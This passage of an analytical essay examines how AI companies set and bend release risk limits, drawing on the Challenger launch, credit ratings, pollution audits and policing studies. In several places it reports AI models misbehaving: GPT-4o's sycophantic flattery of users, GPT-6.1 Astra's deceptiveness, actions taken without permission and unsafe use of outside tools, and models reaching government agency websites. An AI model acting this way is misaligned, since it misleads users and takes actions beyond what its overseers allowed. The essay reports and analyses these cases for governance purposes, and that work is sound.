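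With the earlier values, a benefit B of 1 and a harm H of 99, a company that counts everyone's gains and losses has a limit of 1%. If it counts only its own, and gets the whole benefit but bears a tenth of the harm through lawsuits and lost business, its private harm is 9.9. Its private limit is then 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%.

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 600 each had a 0.5% risk of causing harm, 200 had a 1.5% risk and 200 had a 7% risk. The company estimates these risks honestly in every row below.

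| Limit applied | Models released | Value to the company | Value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 567 | 300 |
| 4% | 800 | 735 | 200 |
| 9% | 1,000 | 782 | −1,000 |

When the company moves from the 1% limit to its private limit, it gains 215 and everyone together loses 1,300. Better forecasting wouldn't help, because the company already knows the risks.

A company rarely collects the whole benefit, because customers usually gain more from a useful model than they pay for it. If it collects 30% of the benefit and bears 10% of the harm, its limit is 0.3/(0.3 + 9.9), or about 3%. If its two shares are equal, the limit is 1%, however small they are. The company's limit is too lax only when its share of the benefit is larger than its share of the harm.

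A company is most likely to accept more risk than suits the public when the possible disaster is worst, because it can't lose more than it is worth. A company worth $500 billion bears at most a tenth of a $5 trillion loss and a hundredth of a $50 trillion loss. As the possible harm grows, the highest probability of disaster that suits the public keeps falling, but the highest probability that suits the company stops falling once the harm is large enough to bankrupt it.

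### When a rival would release anyway

A company may also discount the harm because it expects a competitor to release a similar model. Koessler and colleagues list a rival's likely releases among the strategic considerations in these decisions. If executives believe that 80% of the harm would happen anyway, their release adds only 19.8 of the 99, and the limit rises from 1% to 1/20.8, or about 4.8%.

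The 4.8% figure assumes that the company cares about all the harm it adds, so this discount is separate from the previous problem. A company that bore a tenth of the harm and also applied the discount would have a limit of about 34%.

But this calculation reduces the harm without reducing the benefit. If a rival would cause most of the harm anyway, it would probably provide most of the benefit too, and cutting both the benefit (B) and the harm (H) to a fifth leaves the limit at 1%. The company has a private reason to count the full benefit, because the rival would get the revenue if the company didn't release, but for the public most of that revenue is a transfer from one company to another.

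The reasoning also fails when every company adopts it. Imagine five companies, each with a model that carries a 3% risk. Attackers need only one of the models, so a company that holds back prevents nothing if any rival releases. Let q be the chance that at least one rival does. The harm that the company expects to add is 99 × (1 − q), and its limit becomes:

1/[1 + 99 × (1 − q)]

If q is zero, the limit is 1% and the company holds its model back. If q is above about 67%, the limit exceeds 3% and the company releases. A company that gives each of its four rivals a 25% chance of releasing will put q at 1 − 0.75^4, or 68%. If the rivals make the same estimates, all five companies release, even though each thought any given rival would probably hold back.

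Each company's forecast that the others would release came true because all five acted on it. If they had all expected restraint, they would all have held back. Afterwards, each company can still point to the other releases as proof that it was right. Koessler and colleagues warn of this outcome, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

The argument is sounder when the rival's model is already on the market, since attackers can use it whatever the company decides. A prediction about a rival's next model is much harder to check. A company that releases first never learns what the rival would have done, and its own release may persuade the rival to go ahead.

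Anthropic's rule for pausing now depends partly on its competitors. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the original commitment to pause when safeguards were inadequate. The firm commitment that remains applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its comparable rivals have shown stronger safety measures.

There is a reasonable case for the change. A careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead, and a pledge the company would break under pressure is worse than no pledge, because others may rely on it. But if two companies with this policy were equally advanced and both lacked good safeguards, neither would have a firm duty to wait. Anthropic also has to judge for itself whether its lead is clear.

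A release that complies with the new terms isn't a distortion, but the change of terms may itself have been a shifted threshold. It's unclear from the two versions of the policy whether Anthropic expected to exceed the old limit or had stopped believing that a lone pause would help. As one check on this kind of reasoning, the board and the Trust must still approve decisions that rely heavily on marginal risk.

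### Fixing the limit in advance

Setting a risk limit in advance stops a company from adjusting the limit to fit its risk estimate, but as Koessler and colleagues warned, it creates pressure to skew the estimate instead. AI risk estimates are easy to skew because they depend on many uncertain judgments, and a precise number can make a convenient estimate look rigorous.

When a company uses its risk limit to set a capability threshold, its risk estimates are less directly tied to a particular release, but assessors can still see how their estimates will affect the threshold. Koessler and colleagues suggest several remedies. Regulators could check the company's estimates or make their own, and could require it to use more assessors, with different backgrounds and from outside the company. The company could also break the risk into steps and have a different person estimate each one. For a biological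 attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with finding an idea, another with acquiring the materials, and others with production, formulation and release of the agent.

Splitting a risk estimate among several assessors makes it harder for any one of them to control the result. Suppose the honest estimate is 3 in 1,000, the limit is 1 in 1,000, and the estimate is the product of five probabilities, each supplied by a different assessor. One assessor acting alone would have to cut their probability by two-thirds to meet the limit, which a reviewer would probably notice. But if all five cut theirs by 20%, the estimate falls to 0.98 in 1,000, just under the limit. Separate assessors therefore help much less if they all work for the same company and want the model released.

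Another option is to make the consequences of crossing a limit less drastic. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing one could trigger a notice to the board or a regulator, or further tests, instead of an automatic halt. Assessors would then gain less by keeping the risk estimate low, but executives would have more room to go ahead anyway.

Regulators have difficulty checking a company's risk estimate because an independent estimate needs information from both the company and governments. The company knows what its model can do and how people use it, while governments have intelligence on who might want to misuse it and where society is vulnerable.

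Experts widely share the concern about incentives. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The second-highest average score, 1.54, went to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. The highest, 1.56, went to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, and the lowest, −1.43, to the statement that AI companies alone should set them. According to the survey's summary, companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a limit.

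A survey of opinions can't show how large the bias is, or that it has changed any particular release. The experts answered in autumn 2024, and the survey had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea. Researchers have measured comparable biases in credit ratings and audits, where they have long records of decisions to study.

### Deadlines, retests and unequal scrutiny

A deadline can increase what a company loses by waiting. In the earlier example, waiting lost 15% of the benefit and better safeguards removed three-quarters of the risk, so immediate release made sense only below a risk of 0.2%. If customers would switch to a rival in the meantime, the company might lose 60% of its own benefit. It would then release immediately at any risk below 0.8%, so it would release a model with a 0.5% risk without the better safeguards. The public would lose much less from the delay, because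 those customers would still get a service from the rival. If the company also bore only a tenth of the harm, its limit for immediate release would rise to about 7%.

Some launch dates matter to the public, for example when defenders need a model quickly to find flaws in their own software. In those cases, the company should weigh the harm from delay against the risk of release, and it should be able to say who the delay would harm.

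Repeated testing can distort a risk estimate even when the test is good. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. If the model passes a single run, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.6%, below a 1% limit. But if the company can run the test up to five times and stop at the first pass, a dangerous model has a 41% chance of passing, assuming the runs are independent, and almost every safe model passes. Someone who hears only that the model passed should then put the chance that it is dangerous at about 2.1%, which is above the limit.

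The risk may be much higher given the full test record than given the reported pass alone. If the model failed four times before it passed, the chance that it is dangerous is about 97%, but the company could still truthfully report a pass.

A company sometimes has good reason to test again, because it has fixed a fault in the model or found one in the test. After a real fix, the earlier failures are weaker evidence about the version on sale. A reader can take this into account only if the company discloses every run and explains what changed between them.

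Risk estimates can become biased even when everyone acts in good faith, because people tend to examine unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones. Suppose a set of estimates contains ten errors that make the risk look too high and ten that make it look too low. If reviewers catch five of the overestimates and none of the underestimates, five overestimates and ten underestimates remain, and the estimates now favour release. This motivated reasoning is hard to detect from the corrections alone, because each correction is right.

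When staff disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to launch, the company needs a rule for what happens if neither side can prove its case. If the launch goes ahead by default, those who object have to prove the danger, which has a similar effect to a rule-in standard. A company can create this default without choosing to, just by announcing a launch date.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed the joints, and cold made the rubber slow to spring back into shape. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching because freezing weather was forecast.

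In June 1986, the Rogers Commission reported on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, had recommended waiting until the booster joints were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who oversaw the boosters, challenged this advice during a conference call. During a break that Thiokol requested, a senior executive told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then recommended the launch. The Commission concluded that they had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

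Nobody put a probability on failure the evening before Challenger's launch. The engineers believed that cold made a leak more likely, but they presented the evidence badly. They concentrated on flights with damaged seals, one of which had launched at 75°F, so temperature seemed to matter little. The Commission later included the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 0.3%. The engineers therefore had stronger evidence than they realised. After a break, Thiokol's managers called the evidence inconclusive and supported the launch, although they had no new data. In the terms used for AI releases, that looks like a shaded estimate.

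Estimates also differed within NASA. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

NASA had no minimum launch temperature for the joints, and a Marshall manager objected to inventing one on the eve of a launch. NASA did have a standard that hot gas should not damage the seals. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how that standard eroded. Shuttles came back with damaged seals, engineers and managers studied the damage and judged it acceptable, and that judgment became the starting point for the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The threshold shifted a little at a time over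 several years, and each step seemed reasonable to the people involved.

In 1985, NASA's Marshall center placed a formal constraint on shuttle launches because of damage to the booster seals, and its booster manager then waived the constraint for each later flight. Those waivers were overrides in the strict sense, because the limit stayed in place while NASA kept launching. Whether the final decision to launch Challenger was also an override is more disputed. The Rogers Commission's account supports the view that Thiokol's managers overrode their engineers under pressure from NASA, their customer. Vaughan argued that managers followed NASA's normal procedures and did not knowingly risk lives to keep to a schedule. In her account, they believed the risk was acceptable because pressure to launch had already shaped what they considered normal.

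If Vaughan is right, a written record of the original standard, each revision and the reason for it could have exposed the drift, but looking for dishonest managers would have done little to prevent the accident. The officials with final authority over the launch also never heard about the engineers' objections.

Thiokol engineers told the Commission that NASA normally expected them to show that a launch was safe, but on the evening before the Challenger launch they had to show that it was unsafe. According to Vaughan, Marshall's managers were applying their usual demand for quantitative data. That demand protects people when it is applied to the case for launching, but the managers applied it to the case for delay, so missing data counted in favour of flying.

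Safety cases are meant to put the burden of proof back on those who want to proceed. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed them for training runs. The practices it listed, as summarised by the newsletter thezvi, include dissents and pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that a project has failed and look for the cause. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a run. The newsletter argued that more people should have a veto, including the board and ordinary technical staff. Thiokol's engineers had no veto when they objected to the Challenger launch.

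### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI described one of its own mistaken release decisions in unusual detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

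Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried mostly about its tone and style and did not specifically name sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process did not test for. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' concerns alone, but launched it because users had responded well. It later admitted that "this was the wrong call."

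The software developer Simon Willison (2025) similarly concluded at the time that the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. People often like being flattered, so a sycophantic model can do well in a test of whether users like it. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and it thinks this contributed to the problem. If so, the same bias affected both the training and the test. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want the user approval that the test measured.

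OpenAI had neither estimated the risk from sycophancy nor set a limit on it, so the release didn't strictly override a risk estimate. The case is better evidence about the burden of proof, since OpenAI went ahead with the launch when the testers' impression conflicted with the other side's numbers. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline or commercial pressure, but a company might leave these out when explaining its own decision. The testers' warning is also being judged in hindsight. If testers have vague doubts about most updates and most updates turn out fine, one correct warning is weak evidence of how often the company should listen to them.

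OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. This means that people who object to a launch need less proof. It will also delay some harmless updates, which is acceptable if the delays are short.

### Staff fears and a withheld model

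Mills (2026), in the 24 November Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Staff with direct knowledge of what a release would mean feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees of frontier companies thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

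These claims rest on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and the report doesn't estimate what share of staff agree. Worried employees may be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a journalist. They also know things that outsiders don't, and two dozen people are harder to dismiss than one. Still, the models in question were unreleased, and a fear that executives will make a bad decision isn't evidence that they have made one.

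OpenAI told Mills on the record that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic, also on the record, said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model for more security work. It added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Some staff at the companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Fewer people could then misuse the models, but the company would still have an incentive to use a powerful model on its own research before it had good enough controls.

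OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, announced on 28 September 2026, is evidence on the other side. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes went ahead without permission and turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

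OpenAI gave up a new product while Anthropic had a strong rival on the market, which is hard to explain if profit always wins. But OpenAI gave up less than it might appear. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, and it hoped to use the same underlying model for future versions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users.

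His explanation matters for the private limit because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work harms the customers who pay for it. OpenAI would have borne much of that harm through lost business and complaints, so its interests were fairly close to the public's. The two sets of interests are much further apart when a model helps someone attack a person who has never used it, and the GPT-6.1 decision is weak evidence about what OpenAI would do then. OpenAI's statement also gave no numerical threshold, so outsiders couldn't tell how far the model fell short.

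Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A company that looked only at overreach could reject useful models or make them too cautious.

Incentives can also make the whole decision too cautious. A company may lose more through liability and damage to its reputation, which Koessler and colleagues list among its business risks, than society loses from the harm itself. If a scandal would make a disaster twice as bad for the company as for society as a whole, the company's private harm is 198 and its risk limit is 0.5%, half the right one. The public also notices harm from a released model more readily than the benefits it missed because a model was never released. An executive who mainly wanted to avoid blame might count all of the harm to society but only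 a fifth of the benefit, which gives a risk limit of 0.2%.

Publicity can favour caution too. Announcing that a model is too powerful to release advertises the company's technology and may help the company appear responsible. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra only days after disclosing that its models had accessed the websites of two American government agencies, when a risky launch would have attracted more criticism than usual. These incentives don't make the decision wrong, but they mean that a hold needs the same scrutiny as a release, with a recorded risk estimate and a declared limit to compare it with.

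### Common limits

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed that all frontier developers accept the same limits. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published on 22 November, suggests basing these limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it hasn't seen. Lower scores are better. On OpenAI's own test data, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be.

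He wants developers to agree on a first limit and stay within it until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a replacement for the current method of monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the piece argues that developers should limit how far AI surpasses human intelligence, raise that limit over time, and have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. It also said that pausing the training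 of its most capable models in September had come at a "real competitive cost".

A common limit would directly address the race calculation. In the five-company example, each company released because it put the chance of a rival's release at 68%. If each were confident the others would hold back, that chance would fall towards zero and the limit would return to about 1%. Even a single company's restraint can help if rivals notice it. After OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi urged Anthropic to hold back its next large models until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up.

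A common limit wouldn't make the companies bear more of the harm. If each bears a tenth of it, each has a private limit of about 9%, and an agreement they negotiate among themselves may settle near that figure instead of 1%. They would also be tempted to break a stricter agreement. If a model's risk is 3%, a company that releases it while the others wait expects to gain 1 − 0.03 × 10.9, or about 0.67. The penalty for breaking the agreement would have to be at least two-thirds of the benefit of a release, and more if being alone on the market increased the company's sales.

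Any penalty depends on detecting a breach, and a perplexity limit is hard to police. Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, which makes their scores hard to compare. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which rivals can't use. A company could also keep its perplexity above the limit and improve its model in other ways. For example, chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without changing the score. Near the lowest possible score, which nobody knows, small improvements in perplexity could correspond to large gains in ability. Pachocki therefore wants to use other measurements as well.

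PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports similar criticism from competitors. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable. Pachocki argues that perplexity has tracked general ability for years while other benchmarks became obsolete. That record makes perplexity a plausible warning signal, but it doesn't estimate harm. A limit based on it would still be a capability threshold, and someone would have to work out how that threshold relates to risk.

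The monitoring milestone raises the problem that Koessler and colleagues identified with limits fixed in advance. If the perplexity limit can't move, companies that want to continue will have a reason to say they have reached the milestone. Deciding whether a new monitoring method is good enough takes judgment, and the proposal would work much better if people with no stake in the next model made that decision. According to thezvi, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which could make the decision if the companies did not control it.

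There is nothing to enforce so far, since Pachocki named no first limit or date, and Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that his essay announced no agreement between companies. A law could bind developers that refused to join, and could set the limit to account for the harm that falls on the public. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 30 November for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, without waiting for its rivals to agree.

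## Detecting distortion across many past decisions

Incentives give a company a reason to make biased decisions, but they don't show that it has made any. A single release at an estimated risk of 1.5%, when the company's limit is 1%, may have a good explanation. If the company makes such exceptions year after year, nearly always in favour of release, the pattern needs explaining even if each exception came with a reason.

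Researchers in finance, pollution control, policing and criminal justice have found several ways to look for such patterns. Their methods can show that people's decisions differed from what their own estimates and limits required. Researchers usually need other evidence to show whether the cause was dishonesty, carelessness or something innocent.

### Comparing decisions with the estimator's own output

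The simplest check requires a record of each estimate before anyone adjusted it, the final decision, and preferably the outcome. An auditor measures the difference between the estimate and the decision in each case, then asks whether the differences mostly go in the same direction, whether the stated reasons explain them, and whether they led to better results.

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans or bonds and divides the income into slices, with holders of the safest slice paid first. A credit rating agency used a computer model to calculate what share of each CDO was safe enough for AAA, the top rating. Griffin and Tang compared the model's figure with the share the agency actually rated AAA.

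An earlier version of the paper, Griffin and Tang (2009), gives figures for the same number of CDOs, issued between 1997 and 2007. On average, the model supported an AAA share of 63.4%, but the agency gave 75.5%. The difference of 12.1 percentage points favoured the issuers, as did 84% of the individual adjustments.

Rating agencies said they also considered factors outside their models, such as the experience of a CDO's manager, insurance and back-up sources of cash, but these three explained almost none of the variation in the adjustments. The AAA share that the model supported predicted the adjustments far better. In the fifth of CDOs where that share was smallest, it averaged 42.6% and the agency added 26.8 percentage points. In the fifth where it was largest, the agency added essentially nothing. This is what one would expect if the agency was aiming for a similar AAA share in every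 deal.

CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. In the 2009 figures, an adjustment 10 points larger was associated with roughly 20% higher odds of a more severe downgrade, even with a full set of controls. If the adjustments had reflected good judgment about things the model missed, these CDOs should have held up at least as well as the others.

Griffin and Tang also found that the agency wasn't applying its published limit on the probability of default. Fewer than 2% of the AAA slices from before April 2007 met the AAA limit, and more than 90% met only the limit for AA, a lower rating. From about April 2007, most new deals complied, but the agency kept using the looser limit for the older ones. The adjustments resemble overrides, and the looser limit resembles a shifted threshold.

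Measuring the gap does not require knowing what anyone intended. American regulators had examined more than two million of the agencies' emails and found little beyond a few embarrassing ones, but the ratings still differed from the model. Griffin and Tang acknowledge that some unrecorded feature of the deals might explain the adjustments, which is another reason to keep the size of the gap separate from any accusation.

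Departing from an estimate can be justified, because the person deciding may know something that the estimator doesn't. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm. Because the other 10% did not, it makes sense to check the outcomes of overrides before condemning them in general.

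This method can miss distortion that happens before the estimator produces its answer. The banks that assembled CDOs had free access to the rating agencies' software, so they could often predict the result and rearrange a deal before asking for a rating. Similarly, if a company's assessors shade their estimate from the start, it will match the decision. The method also assumes that the estimator is accurate, so a company that followed a very inaccurate risk model would pass.

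### Fitting the implied threshold

If a company records a risk estimate for every model, including the ones it holds back, an auditor can estimate the risk limit its decisions imply. Suppose a company with a declared limit of 1% makes twelve decisions in a year.

| Decision | Estimated risks |
|---|---|
| Released | 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.8%, 1.5%, 2.5% |
| Held back | 1.2%, 2%, 4%, 6% |

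The usual tool is logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the chance that the company holds a model back as the estimated risk rises. In this case the curve is:

ln(chance of holding ÷ chance of releasing) = b × (ln p − ln t)

Here p is the estimated risk, b is how sharply the company responds to risk, and t is the implied threshold, the risk at which the company is equally likely to hold or release. The best-fitting curve for these twelve decisions has a threshold of about 1.8%, nearly twice the declared limit.

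But twelve decisions are too few to estimate t precisely. The 95% interval, the range of thresholds roughly consistent with the record, runs from about 0.8% to about 8%. The company may have been applying its declared limit somewhat inconsistently, or applying a limit several times as high. The interval is also approximate, because the standard way of calculating it works best with larger samples.

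With 120 decisions in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 1.4–2.3%, which excludes the declared limit. Collecting that many would take a decade at twelve decisions a year, and the company's policy and staff would probably change several times before then.

A more consistent record doesn't necessarily give a more precise estimate of the company's risk threshold. If the company had released every model with an estimated risk of 0.8% or less and held back every model at 1.2% or more, any threshold between those figures would fit its decisions equally well.

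Anyone can see without a regression that the releases at 1.5% and 2.5% exceeded the declared limit, and that the company held back a safer model at 1.2%. The regression is more useful when a company has declared no numerical limit, as is the case with frontier developers, or when an auditor wants to know whether a few exceptions are part of a pattern.

Researchers often have to work without recorded estimates. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) studied how suspicious police officers in North Carolina had to be before they searched a driver. Officers don't write down the probability that a driver is carrying drugs or weapons, so the researchers had to infer both the probabilities and the search thresholds from data on 4.5 million traffic stops.

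Recorded estimates make distortion easier to detect only if assessors record them honestly. Suppose the true estimates for the two doubtful releases were 1.5% and 2.5%, but assessors wrote 0.9% and 0.95%. The implied threshold would then fall between 0.95% and 1.2%, and the company would appear to follow its rule exactly.

An incomplete record can also mislead. If the company drops its riskiest projects before anyone makes a formal estimate, the record will lack the holds that would have shown where its limit lies. Mixing different kinds of decision can mislead too, because each kind may have its own threshold. The South African clinicians, for example, had very different implied thresholds for stable and unstable patients.

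### Looking for results just under the limit

An assessor who wants a model to pass doesn't need to lower a risk estimate that is already under the limit, and might lower one above the limit only enough to pass. If many assessors do this, many estimates will fall just under the limit and few just above it.

An auditor can look for that pattern with a density test, which needs only the reported results and the limit. The auditor divides the results into narrow bands and counts how many fall in each. Without manipulation, the counts should change gradually from one band to the next. The auditor fits a smooth curve to the counts in the bands further from the limit, then checks whether the counts in the bands on either side of the limit depart from that curve.

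Suppose 40 risk estimates fall close to a 1% limit. The smooth curve predicts that half should be above it, but 30 are below, and so pass, while 10 are above. If the curve is right, the chance of 30 or more passing is about 1 in 900.

Estimates can also cluster just under the limit for honest reasons. A company may keep adding safeguards until the residual risk is below the limit and then stop, because more safeguards would cost money or annoy users. Its estimates would then gather around 0.9% even if no one had shaded them. To tell the two explanations apart, someone has to measure the same risk independently.

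In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) looked for distortion across many pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, well below the estimated cost of a proper one.

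The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system, and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported.
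- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. Auditors knew that this could happen, but not where.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more.

The engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. This let the researchers compare reported with actual pollution in both groups.

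Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' repeat readings. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. The engineers' results ruled out the innocent explanations for why the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, or the regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants naturally met, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too.

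Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The same auditors reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so better auditors joining the scheme don't fully explain the improvement. Plants under the new system also polluted less, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

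Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers', so some crowding remained. Duflo and colleagues also can't tell how much each change contributed, because they introduced most of them together. A regulator that copied only the random assignment might see a much smaller effect.

The auditors in Gujarat also reported fewer very low particle readings than the engineers found. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors may have found it cheaper to write down a reading that just passed than to take a proper sample and document a very low one, so some false reports probably overstated the pollution. A cluster of reported values just under a limit can therefore mean either that assessors lowered bad results or that they didn't take measurements.

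Assessors could defeat a density test by lowering a bad estimate well below the limit, to 0.3% instead of 0.9%. The test also fails if assessors report only a broad band, such as 0.1% to 1%, because nobody can see whether their estimates gather at the top of it. A band that broad may be all the precision they can justify, so the auditor would have to look at the underlying test results instead.

### Comparing outcomes among approved cases

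Another approach is to set aside the estimates and look at what happened after the decisions. The economist Gary Becker proposed it for detecting discrimination in lending. If a bank holds minority applicants to a stricter standard, the ones who get loans should repay more often than white borrowers, because the bank approved only the safest. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) calls this outcome test one of the most popular ways to look for discrimination.

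The outcome test needs only the results of approved cases, divided into groups. For AI, an auditor might compare the incident rates of a company's flagship models after release with those of its minor models. A higher rate among the flagships would suggest that the company is more lenient when more money is at stake.

The outcome test can mislead because a limit determines the risk of the marginal case, the one that only just passes, whereas the auditor sees the average over all the cases that passed. In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance, regardless of race, so they find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers. An auditor using the outcome test would wrongly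 conclude that officers search black drivers on weaker suspicion.

The same thing can happen with AI releases. Imagine a company that releases 100 models of each of three kinds.

| Kind of model | Limit applied | Risks of the released models | Average rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1% | 80 at 0.1%, 20 at 0.9% | 0.26% |
| Biology | 1% | 20 at 0.1%, 80 at 0.9% | 0.74% |
| Cybersecurity | 2% | 90 at 0.1%, 10 at 1.9% | 0.28% |

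The company applies the same limit to the biology and coding models, but the biology models cause harm nearly three times as often because more of them are close to the limit. The cybersecurity models cause harm about as often as the coding models, although the company applies a limit twice as high to them. An auditor who compared average harm rates would wrongly accuse the company of leniency toward the biology models and miss its leniency toward the cybersecurity models.

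Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. Simoiu and colleagues dealt with it by estimating the thresholds directly. For each racial group in each police department, they needed to know the search threshold, the average chance that a driver was carrying contraband, and how much that chance varied between drivers. The records showed only the share of drivers whom officers searched and the share of searches that found contraband. Many combinations of the three unknowns would fit those two rates equally well.

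They made the problem solvable by assuming that the distribution of risk depended on one effect for each racial group and one for each department, instead of being set separately for every combination. With four groups and 100 departments, that left 606 unknowns to estimate from 800 observed rates.

| Drivers | Share searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated search threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
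| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The outcome test suggests discrimination against Asian drivers, since searches of them succeeded less often than searches of white drivers, but the estimated thresholds for the two groups are close. Searches of black drivers succeeded only slightly less often than searches of white drivers, but the estimated threshold for black drivers was less than half that for white drivers.

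In Raleigh, the two methods gave opposite results. Searches of black drivers found contraband 16% of the time and searches of white drivers 13%, which taken alone suggests bias against white drivers. The estimated threshold was 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues think that officers in Raleigh could more easily tell which black drivers were carrying contraband, perhaps because more of it was in plain view. They say it's hard to be certain which method is right there, but give several reasons to prefer their own.

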